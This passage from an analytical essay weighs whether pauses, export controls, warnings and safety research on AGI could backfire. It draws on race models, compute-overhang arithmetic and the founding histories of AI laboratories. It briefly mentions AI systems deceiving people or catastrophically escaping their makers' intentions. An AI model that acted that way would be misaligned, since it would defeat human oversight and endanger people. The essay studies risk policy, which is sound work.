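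Airlines, however, know their risks from millions of flights, and there is no such record for AGI catastrophes. One reader of the essay suggested that how well an estimate is grounded matters more than its size. A one-in-a-trillion chance calculated from good astronomical data should be taken seriously, while an invented number could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar complaint about arguments that rely on "even just a 1% chance". In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), he argues that bold claims about the distant future shouldn't be given even a 1% probability without evidence, because anyone can invent more of them. He would assign a probability below 10^−100, for example, to a future in which everyone has to listen to endless Christmas carols. Richard Yetter-Chappell, whose argument Thorstad was criticising,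 replied that he had only been explaining how expected value works, and that calling a hypothesis "inconclusive" doesn't make its probability negligible.

Both are right. A critic who says the evidence for near-term AGI is inconclusive has not shown that *p* is negligible. A campaigner who wants governments to act on a 1% chance has to explain where the 1% comes from. Thorstad's complaint also applies to *q*, because it is just as easy to invent a story in which an intervention ends the world.

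The case for action doesn't depend on counting astronomical numbers of future people either. Thorstad quotes an estimate by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. If we count only the 8 billion people now alive, a 1 in 100,000 chance saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. Rich countries routinely spend far more than that to prevent a death on the roads. But the estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, and a 1 in 100,000 chance that the spending causes such a catastrophe would cancel the benefit.

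Thorstad lists proposed cut-offs below which a chance could be ignored, from the Marquis de Condorcet's 1 in 100,000 to Bradley Monton's 5 × 10^−16. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why any such cut-off has awkward results. In its example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each swap seems worth taking, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of surviving the night.

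Accepting every swap is reckless, but refusing at some point is timid, because it means giving up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only alternative is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of risky choice has one of these three faults. Decisions about AGI projects rarely depend on which fault we accept. The risk from a frontier developer is probably far above any proposed cut-off. With a hopeless start-up, we usually lose the ability to tell whether *p* × *r* is larger than *q* long before the chances become that small.

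### Waiting for a clear sign

Someone who accepts all this may still prefer to wait until AGI is clearly close. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, argues that no such moment will come. He cites a 1968 experiment in which Latané and Darley put students in a room that gradually filled with smoke. In five out of eight groups of three, nobody reported it. Students on their own responded 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks the students who didn't respond were mostly afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but people leave when it rings because they know everyone else has heard it too.

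He expects the signs that AGI is near to be ambiguous. Experts can explain away each advance by saying the task was easier than it looked, as chess turned out to be. They also judge how far away a technology is by how hard it feels, which can mislead even the people who are about to build it. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he produced one.

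These examples are hand-picked, and Yudkowsky concedes that people also said "fifty years" when it was true. They show that experts can be badly wrong shortly before a breakthrough, but not how often this happens. His prediction that the signs would always be arguable has held up well. In September 2026, Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, while other experts thought today's methods would never get there. But Yudkowsky also expected that it would be embarrassing to say AGI was even ten years away until very near the end. The heads of leading laboratories now openly say it is closer than that, so either he was wrong about this or there is very little time left.

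*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) asks how anyone could tell when a crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project would achieve AGI within a few years. It calls the period when this is possible a "runway". Money speeds up research only if a problem has enough "surface area", meaning parts that many people can work on at once. If the US government had spent 40% of GDP on nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still would not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on. By 1942 scientists had divided the work into problems such as enrichment and metallurgy, and spending that peaked at about 0.4% of GDP was enough to build one.

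Governments can misjudge this. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative from 1983 to 1993, when AI was nowhere near ready. Levin and Maas propose six signs that the runway is close:

1. Researchers can list the remaining problems whose solutions would add up to AGI.
2. They know how performance grows with compute, data and training time.
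3. Progress depends more on things money can buy than on rare insights.
4. There are several promising ways around each obstacle, and teams can try them at the same time.
5. Experiments give quick results.
6. Well-informed companies and governments start to behave as if AGI were within reach.

In 2020 Levin and Maas thought the field probably hadn't reached the runway, largely because the sixth sign was missing. No AI laboratory had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding, although five technology companies had research budgets of more than $10 billion a year and could have paid for it. Frontier developers now spend many billions of dollars a year, so that evidence has reversed. Experiments also give quick results in programming and mathematics, though not in work that requires judgement. The first sign is still missing, since researchers disagree about which abilities today's systems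 lack and whether language models can acquire them. The spending is ambiguous too, because investors may expect large profits from AI that falls short of AGI.

Levin and Maas also give a good reason not to wait for the runway. While AGI looks distant, a state gives up little by agreeing to limits. Once a crash programme looks feasible, each state has a strong motive to start one before its rivals do. So the evidence that would make a treaty most valuable would also make it hardest to negotiate. There may also be no runway, if a single inexpensive discovery suddenly turns existing systems into AGI.

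The problem with acting early is that nobody may know how to use the extra time. This is why Amodei believes that pausing in 2023 "made little sense". The models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks that even an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. In terms of the rule, *r* was close to zero in 2023 and is now substantial. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in not pausing then, but the argument is still reasonable as applied to technical research.

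The argument is much weaker when applied to laws and treaties, which take years to prepare. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act came into force in August 2024, with many of its requirements due later. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993, after more than a decade of talks, and took effect in 1997. If a treaty takes four years and clear signs of AGI appear two years before it arrives, governments that wait for the signs will be two years late. If Demis Hassabis is right that AGI is two to three years away, even governments that start now may not finish in time.

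This reply supports early preparation more than an early pause. Drafting laws and planning how to inspect data centres require few resources and don't delay research, so they can be worthwhile at a much lower *p* than a halt to training would be. Amodei himself was already advocating regulation when he testified to the US Senate in July 2023. Yudkowsky borrows Stuart Russell's analogy that if we knew aliens would land in thirty years, we would start thinking about it today. He adds that anyone who wants to wait should have a schedule of what to do and when, and that people without one are probably just procrastinating.

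### The cost of a false alarm

If governments restrict AI and the danger turns out not to exist, the main loss is whatever ordinary AI would have achieved in the meantime. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Suppose, more modestly, that better AI would prevent 3 million deaths a year, about 5% of the world total, and that a pause delays this by one year. In the example with a *p* of 20%, the intervention lowers the risk by a net 1.9 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that saves about 150 million lives in expectation, far more than the 3 million lost to the delay. If *p* were 0.1% and the pause halved it without any backfire, the expected gain would be 4 million lives, only 1 million more than the delay would lose.

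The harm from intervening also depends on the kind of intervention. Closing a five-person start-up delays no cures, but a strict cap on compute could slow drug discovery along with everything else that needs compute. A pause in training would leave existing models in use, so it would sacrifice only the benefits of better ones. Someone who opposes a pause because AI has nearly stopped improving can't also claim that the pause would deprive us of great medical advances.

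A false alarm also damages the credibility of the people who raised it. Yudkowsky can't remember ever leaving a building because of a fire alarm and finding a real fire, yet people put up with false alarms because they lose only a few minutes. Governments would be much less forgiving if they had halted an industry for nothing. People who give warnings can limit the damage by stating a probability and a time frame. If nobody has built AGI by the end of 2036, someone who promised it by 2030 will look foolish, but not someone who gave it a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2036.

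Badly argued warnings can do similar damage. Karnofsky first came across the argument about AI risk in 2007. For years he gave little weight to some of the people who made it, because they tended to draw very unusual conclusions from simple logic without investigating deeply. His eventual change of mind was a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to fund work on the problem.

A loss of credibility can easily outweigh the good a warning does. Suppose a campaign against a hopeless start-up removes 0.05 points of risk, but also lowers from 50% to 40% the chance that governments will respond to a later warning about a frontier developer. If their response would have removed 2 points of risk, the lost credibility adds 0.2 points of expected risk, four times as much as the campaign removed.

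## Could intervention bring AGI sooner?

An intervention can backfire by bringing AGI closer, which leaves researchers and governments less time to make it safe. Critics suggest that warnings attract founders and money to AGI, that computing power accumulates during a pause, and that limits on chips push developers to use computing power more efficiently. Dario Amodei raised a similar worry on the 2011 call with Karnofsky and Tallinn, long before he ran an AI company. He said nobody understood the supposed bomb, so the actions people associated with defusing it might be "the ones most likely to set off the bomb".

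### Warnings that recruit

In February 2023 Sam Altman tweeted that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". The rest of the tweet, quoted in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), credits Yudkowsky with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding and being "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman was hardly neutral, since Yudkowsky had been blaming people like him for the likely end of humanity, but the history partly supports his claim.

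Demis Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. According to Hodson, his talk there was a pretext for getting a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the event. Business Insider reports that Hassabis knew Thiel loved chess and talked to him about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, and that Thiel agreed to meet DeepMind's founders the next day. Thiel invested £1.4 million of the £2 million DeepMind raised. Keach Hagey (2025) adds in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* that Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's founders and helped connect the company with Thiel.

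Yudkowsky's circle clearly helped DeepMind, but it is much less clear that his warnings did. At the previous year's summit, Thiel had said his biggest fear was that the singularity, the upheaval expected to follow AGI, would take too long to come. Yudkowsky himself had at first wanted to hasten it. Hassabis needed a rich AGI enthusiast, and he could have met one at a conference where nobody discussed the dangers.

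The emails about OpenAI's founding are better evidence that warnings about AI can recruit people to build it. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google already owned DeepMind. The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

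Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* alarmed Musk about the dangers of AGI, and he then turned to building it himself, as Goertzel (2026) recalls in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*. Musk also feared that Hassabis would create an "AGI dictatorship", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Before OpenAI's launch, he told his co-founders to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, because the smaller sum would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. Two months after the launch, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

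In this case, people heard a warning, believed it and responded by starting another AGI project. Anthropic's founders did something similar. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Windows Central, describes a chain of distrust in which Musk, Altman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI because they didn't trust Hassabis with AGI, and some of OpenAI's staff then left to form Anthropic. One of them was Amodei, who had helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. He and his colleagues would probably have gone on building large models at OpenAI, so the split increased the number of competitors more than the number of researchers.

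In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in July he announced a new AGI company, xAI. The letter can't have given him the idea, because he had registered the company about two weeks before it appeared. But he is another example of somebody who feared AGI and decided to build it. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) accuses people who warn of extinction of being among the industry's biggest champions. That is fair to Musk, but not to those who warned and never built anything. Their warnings can still lead someone like Musk to build AGI, though, and one billionaire who does so can outweigh thousands of readers who decide to oppose it.

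### What would have happened without the warnings

To judge how much sooner AGI will come because of all this, we have to guess what the same people and money would have done otherwise. Most of the researchers would have worked on deep learning anyway. Sutskever had helped to create AlexNet, the image-recognition program whose success in 2012 set off the deep learning boom for reasons unrelated to fears about AGI. According to the OpenAI emails, by early 2016 Facebook had offered one of OpenAI's founders about $1.25 million a year and was paying another researcher $800,000. It was willing to pay this much mostly because deep learning was already useful to its business. Google's researchers invented the transformer a year later.

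But these companies might not have aimed at AGI so early. Altman recalled that in 2014 people were "afraid to talk to me" because he wanted to start an AGI project (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI then bet on ever larger language models sooner than its rivals did. Google held back its own chatbot until the success of ChatGPT, released in November 2022, forced it to hurry. *The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline* imagines a world in which Yudkowsky never spoke to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, and the public discovers language models in a "productivity spring" in 2025, more than two years later than it really did. The essay acknowledges that fiction is weak evidence.

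Some people close to these events think the effect was large. In a comment quoted in Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023), Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace of LessWrong say that their community and its allies played a "pretty substantial role" in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They are quite uncertain, but would feel better about a world without the three companies. The economist Tyler Cowen, who runs the blog, agrees that the community was influential but is glad it was.

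A speed-up of one to a few years seems plausible, nearly all of it through OpenAI. More than a decade is hard to believe because Google and Facebook were already bidding so much for the same researchers.

The warnings also did some good. *The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline* argues that people who blame Yudkowsky for the race forget that, without the warnings, the leading companies would also have lacked their early concern for safety. According to Hodson, Google and DeepMind signed an agreement before the acquisition that gave an ethics board control of any future AGI. Altman's first plans for OpenAI made safety "a first-class requirement" and gave its board a veto over releasing technology that might endanger humanity. Such promises are easy to make while AGI is distant, so they are weak evidence that anyone is safer.

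The research that followed is better evidence. In 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published a method for training AI from people's judgements of its behaviour. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023) credits later versions of the method with turning "ungovernable" language models into helpful assistants. Those versions also made ChatGPT good enough to become a popular product. As Belrose points out, work on making AI safe is almost inseparable from work on making it capable, so even the safety research probably brought AGI closer.

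The early warnings probably brought AGI somewhat sooner, but it doesn't follow that the world would be safer if everyone had kept quiet. If they brought it two years sooner, they did net harm only if people would have used those years to reduce the risk by more than the warnings did. Without the warnings, hardly anyone would have been working on safety, so those years would have been worth much less than two extra years now, when thousands of people could use them.

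The argument is also much weaker against new warnings. In 2010 an unknown company could meet its main backer through a single conference. By September 2026, optimism about AI had been the main driver of stock market gains for a year, according to Digital Journal's *Slow the AI race?* (2026). Few investors still need a warning to learn that AGI might be important. A warning could still bring AGI sooner by drawing attention to an obscure idea, for example if someone publicly names a neglected method as the most dangerous route to AGI.

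### Compute that builds up during a pause

The usual argument that a pause would backfire concerns compute overhang, the computing power that builds up unused during a pause and allows a sudden jump when it ends. Belrose made the case in 2023:

1. Most proposals would stop developers from training better models but would let chip makers go on improving their chips, which have many other uses.
2. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar buys in graphics chips doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty.
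3. If governments lift the pause all at once, developers can immediately use the better chips to train much more powerful models.
4. People make AI safe by testing each system, correcting its faults and using it to help with the next one. A sudden jump leaves too little time for this.

Belrose thinks almost all the risk of AI catastrophically escaping its makers' intentions comes from such jumps. Lifting the pause gradually would help, but Belrose doubts politicians would follow a careful schedule, and the chips available for training would still improve faster than without a pause.

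This is an argument about the speed of progress after a pause, which is easy to confuse with the date at which AGI arrives. Suppose that AGI needs 24 doublings of effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, and that effective compute now goes through 2.4 doublings a year. Better chips provide 0.4 of a doubling (Belrose's rate), higher spending provides 1, and better algorithms provide 1. Without a pause, AGI arrives in year 10. The other rows assume a five-year pause that starts today and that everyone obeys:

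| What happens | Jump when the pause ends | Doublings a year afterwards | AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | None | 2.4 | Year 10 |
| Only chips improve during the pause | 4-fold | 2.4 | Year 14.2 |
| Chips and algorithms improve | 128-fold | 2.4 | Year 12.1 |
| All the missed progress returns at once | 4,096-fold | 2.4 | Year 10 |
| Only chips improve, then growth doubles | 4-fold | 4.8 | Year 9.6 |
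| Only chips improve, then spending stays flat | 4-fold | 1.4 | Year 20.7 |

If only chips improve during a five-year pause, developers get ten months of ordinary progress at once when it ends. Even if developers recover all the missed progress in a single day, AGI arrives no earlier than it would have without the pause. An overhang normally brings progress back to the old trend at most.

A pause brings AGI sooner only if it makes later growth faster than it would have been. With a 4-fold jump, developers would have 22 doublings left and would need more than 4.4 a year, almost twice the old rate, to beat the original date. A government might manage this with a crash programme if the debate over the pause had convinced it that AGI was the key to military power. But a pause can't bring AGI forward if AGI would otherwise have arrived before the pause ended. If Hassabis is right that AGI is two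 to three years away, a five-year pause would delay it by at least two years.

Belrose's concern about safety still holds given this arithmetic. A 128-fold jump packs almost three years of progress into the time it takes to train a model or two. If the jump also took AI past the point where it could do most AI research, the next steps might come even faster. Without the pause, AI would have reached that point sooner, but people would have had more experience with the systems just below it. Whether the extra years make up for that lost experience depends on how well people can use them with only older models to study. Belrose is pessimistic because researchers achieved little on safety before they could experiment on GPT-3, which was something like a general intelligence. That worry is weaker now if Amodei is right about how much researchers can learn from today's models.

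The hardware overhang also depends on how long the pause lasts. At Belrose's rate, chips improve by only about 15% in six months, so a pause that short would create almost none.

### Overhangs in other technologies

If overhangs were common, we should be able to find them in other technologies. For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger examined several hundred graphs from a database of 135 entries and a set of 21 case studies. He found no good examples of a war, law or other outside cause halting a technology's progress while an important input kept improving, after which the technology caught up.

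The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War drew industry into other work, and didn't seriously resume until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers couldn't easily get one until after 1958, and in 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Speeds then rose very quickly for two years but didn't quite reach the old trend before progress stopped again.

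Optical cables and particle accelerators also went through slow periods followed by fast ones, but the slow periods came from technical problems with the existing designs. US Prohibition was a real ban, and industry in general improved a great deal before it ended in 1933. Heninger couldn't find data on production costs, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before, so alcohol probably hadn't suddenly become cheap. In the LessWrong discussion of the study, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, the US navy between the world wars came up as another possible partial example. But the other great powers' navies didn't follow the same pattern, and the size of a navy depends mostly on how threatened a country feels.

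Heninger suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare:

- Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974 biologists halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and a year later they replaced the halt with strict guidelines. The rules are still stricter than they were before the halt.
- A ban destroys excitement about a technology. Investors move their money elsewhere, students choose other careers, and the talent is slow to come back.
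- The input may stop improving so quickly. Record-breaking cars are a negligible part of the market for jet engines, but AI is one of the main markets for advanced chips.

His search is a good reason not to assume a large jump by default, but it isn't strong evidence against one. Very few of the technologies in his data went through a complete ban followed by a complete repeal, so most of them can't show whether a jump would follow. His point about chips is also weaker than it was in 2023, because developers now need huge numbers of chips to run models for customers, and most of that demand would continue during a pause in training.

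### A pause that ends the boom

According to a newer argument against pausing, the result would be almost the opposite of an overhang. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, posted on LessWrong on 30 November 2026, wolajacy (2026) argued that only two basic forces drive AI progress, Moore's law (the long-run improvement of chips) and rising investment. Investment depends on momentum, the price of debt and the mood of the market, so a pause would probably cause an AI winter, a period in which money and interest leave the field, and only Moore's law would still drive progress.

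In the example above, chips alone would take 55 years after the pause to provide the remaining 22 doublings, so AGI would arrive in year 60. But wolajacy's two forces don't include better algorithms. If algorithms keep improving at the old rate while spending stays flat, AGI arrives in about year 21 (last row of the table), which is still more than twice as long as it would take without a pause.

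The argument is right that much rests on expectations. Digital Journal reports that enthusiasm for AI has kept share prices very high despite an American war with Iran and soaring energy prices. That enthusiasm can fade quickly. But developers also sell products that people use every day, and those would keep earning money during a pause in training. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Geoffrey Irving, 2026) describes a pause in which a single company stops training more capable models and moves its staff to safety research and products instead of firing them. If nobody else joins, it resumes training. Investors would still dislike this, but it is much less likely to destroy the industry than an open-ended ban.

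Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks that if AI development stopped, there is little risk it would stay stopped for an extremely long time. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about it.

Nuclear power is a reason to be less confident than Grace. It was getting steadily cheaper in the 1960s, but the cost of new American reactors rose sharply as safety rules tightened and never returned to the old trend. A valuable technology can therefore stall for decades even when people still know how to build it. AI would probably recover faster, since training a model takes months and building a reactor takes years, but a long stall is a real possibility.

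A critic of pauses can worry that either a jump or a stall might follow, but can't expect both, because a large jump requires investors who are ready to pay for huge training runs as soon as the pause ends, and a stall requires that they have lost interest. A stall would delay AGI well beyond the end of the pause instead of bringing it sooner. wolajacy considers that a disaster, believing that never building superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate risk of extinction. Someone who thinks the risk is high may consider the delay the best outcome available.

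### Export controls and efficient models

A limit on chips might bring AGI sooner by forcing developers to find better methods. Belrose expected a similar effect from a pause on large models. Developers would comply with the letter of the rules by building models with fewer parameters and using them more efficiently, which would distort research in unpredictable ways.

American export controls are the best test so far. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Nvidia responded by designing the H800, a version of its leading chip that passed data to neighbouring chips at less than half the speed. The government restricted the H800 a year later, but by then Chinese companies had bought many of them.

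One buyer was the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Its technical report on its V3 model, published in December 2024, describes several ways of saving compute:

- The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token.
- It compresses its record of the earlier text, so that it needs less memory.
- It does much of its arithmetic with less precise numbers, which chips can process faster.
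- The training software keeps the chips calculating while data travels between them, which partly makes up for the H800's slow connections.

The full training run took 2,048 chips about two months. At $2 per chip per hour, that comes to $5.6 million, not counting earlier experiments. Only the last of these savings is clearly a response to the controls, although many people concluded from the low figure that the controls had backfired. The other savings would help any developer, and Google's researchers had been using only part of a large model at a time since 2017. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. The controls probably made DeepSeek work harder on efficiency, but they also left it with less compute.

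DeepSeek published its methods, so American developers could use them too, with many more chips. This is the most plausible way for the controls to have brought AGI sooner. A method that halves the compute needed for a given result has the same effect as doubling the compute, which takes about five months at the rate assumed in the table. But the controls sped up progress only if they led to methods that nobody would otherwise have found for some time. Since every developer wants to save compute, any speedup was probably weeks or a few months.

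The controls have also given Chinese developers a reason to buy from Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. In December 2026, DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. This is an important step because software and engineers' habits had kept developers on Nvidia chips. But answering users' questions is easier to move to new chips than training a frontier model, which takes thousands of chips working together for weeks.

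Huawei is also a long way from replacing the chips that the controls have kept out. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

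At the rate in the table, a 14-fold shortage of compute would put a developer about a year and seven months behind, yet the best Chinese models trail the American frontier by only months. The comparison is rough, because a single site doesn't represent a whole country's compute and a developer can spread its work over several sites. Chinese developers also learn from published research and from the behaviour of American models, and some have rented or smuggled restricted chips. Still, the short lag suggests that efficient methods and copying have made up for much of the missing hardware.

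Lifland argues that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. If so, the controls can provide some time but can't replace an international agreement.

So far, the controls have probably slowed China's AGI projects but had little effect on when AGI will first be built anywhere. The leading American developers never lost access to chips, and they may have gained slightly because Nvidia could sell them chips that would otherwise have gone to China. The controls may therefore have brought the first AGI slightly closer, though they were meant to hold back only China.

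A worldwide cap on compute would work differently, because no developer could combine the new methods with unlimited chips. Suppose, in the same example, that governments froze compute at today's level. If algorithms kept improving at one doubling a year, AGI would take 24 years instead of 10. If the cap pushed researchers to improve them twice as fast, it would take 12. The cap would bring AGI sooner only if it made algorithms improve more than 2.4 times as fast, which is unlikely, especially with less compute for testing ideas. But a fixed cap would become less effective every year, so governments would have to keep lowering it.

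## Could intervention make development more reckless or more secret?

An intervention can backfire even if it doesn't change when AGI arrives. Developers may skip safety tests if they feel rushed, and they may hide their work or move it to a country with weaker rules if they feel targeted. Several researchers have modeled the effect of time pressure mathematically, as a race in which each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

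### Giving up safety to win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a race to build the first powerful AI:

1. There are *n* teams. Each has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum, *µ*.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI works properly with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
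5. To each team, its own success is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an *e* of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an *e* of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum *µ* determines how much skill matters. If *µ* is 0.1, dropping all precautions can help a team ten times as much as the greatest possible advantage in skill. If *µ* is 10, recklessness rarely changes the result.

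Suppose two bitter enemies, with an *e* of 1, know each other's capabilities. The leader's capability is 1.5 and the laggard's is 1.1. If the laggard drops every precaution, its score is 1.1. To stay ahead, the leader has to keep 1.5 − *s* at 1.1 or more, so its safety level can't exceed 0.4. At that level, the leader wins with a 60% chance of disaster. If the laggard's capability is only 0.3, the leader can be completely safe and still win. With less enmity, the laggard has less reason to gamble, and the leader's safety level is the gap in capability divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

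If teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, lowering *s* by a small amount *d* raises a team's chance of winning by *d*/*µ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and its AI would now be more dangerous if it did, which lowers its expected payoff by *d*/*n*. These effects cancel out when *s* = *µ*/(*e* × *n*). If *µ*/(*e* × *n*) is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

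With *µ* at 2, the paper's formulas give these average risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous. Adding teams usually does too, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. For example, when enmity (*e*) is 0.5 and the importance of skill (*µ*) is 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

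More surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about their own strength or their rivals'. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a new reason to take risks.

The model assumes that safety only holds a team back. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a LessWrong post about the paper, objected that a team may need some kinds of safety for its AI to work in the real world at all. Training from human feedback, for example, made language models both safer and more useful. The commenter also suggested adding a government regulator. Because the model lacks one, we can use it to study how teams might respond to news or hostility, but not how well a law would restrain them.

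### News about rivals

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to the case in which no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, because researchers had no idea how hard AI was or which approach would work. That is much less true now, because developers publish their AI systems' scores and independent testers rank the systems. If the 2013 model is right, this openness has made racing more tempting.

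A warning can have the same effect. Suppose the leader in the example is taking every precaution and believes the laggard's capability is 0.3. If a newspaper then reports, even falsely, that the laggard has reached 1.1, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.4, and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 60%. Campaigners trying to alarm the public about a particular laboratory should therefore consider how its competitors will react. Fear of DeepMind helped to create OpenAI, and the success of ChatGPT later made Google hurry.

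By the same logic, a race can become less intense if developers believe AGI is hopeless. A developer that thinks none of its rivals has any chance can take the time to be careful, so the no-chance claim may have made the world a little safer while people believed it. But one impressive result from a rival can change that belief and intensify the race again.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) find that information about rivals can lead states to compete less if they discover that they are far apart, or to cut safety drastically if they discover that they are close. In their model, it is usually safer for everyone's capabilities to be public than for each state to know only its own. The exception is a very decisive race, in which a small lead makes victory much more likely. Armstrong and colleagues assume the most decisive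 race possible, since the highest score always wins, which helps to explain why openness looks worse in their results. Whether openness is dangerous in a race between AGI projects depends on how much a lead of a few months is worth. Such a lead could be worth almost everything if AI's improvement of itself runs away, but much less if progress stays gradual.

A race can become less dangerous when the laggard catches up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy a technology now or wait until they understand its risks. A laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, waits unless it catches up. But a very hostile laggard that is fairly close deploys early to try to win, and the shared risk falls if it draws level.

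Slowing only one side can therefore help or harm. Slowing the leader may bring a patient laggard close enough to start a dangerous race, but it may also make a desperate one less reckless. Slowing the laggard, for example with export controls on chips, may persuade it to give up, or may leave it just far enough behind that it takes more risks to catch up.

### When safety research makes people bolder

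Stafford and colleagues show that even paying for safety research, which looks like the gentlest intervention, can fail. States that are avoiding the riskiest version of a technology may decide to use it if research makes it safer.

Suppose a state considers losing the race 40% as bad as a disaster, and can deploy either a cautious or a powerful version of its AI. The cautious version has a 5% chance of disaster and otherwise wins half the time. The powerful version has a 30% chance of disaster and otherwise wins 90% of the time. If a disaster counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.24, for the cautious version and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.4, or about 0.33, for the powerful one, so the state deploys the cautious version.

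Researchers then halve the powerful version's chance of disaster, from 30% to 15%. Its expected loss falls to about 0.18, and the state switches to it. The world's chance of disaster therefore triples, from 5% to 15%. To make the world safer than it was before, the researchers would have to get the powerful version's risk below 5%.

But if the state considers losing to be 80% as bad as a disaster, it prefers the powerful version even at a 30% risk, so the same research halves the real risk. Today's frontier developers probably resemble this state more than the first, because they already release the most capable models they can sell. Safety research can still make them bolder about the next generation, so it works best alongside a rule about how much risk they may take.

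### A government crash programme

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Earlier that year, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to whoever built it first, so the United States and its allies had to build it first.

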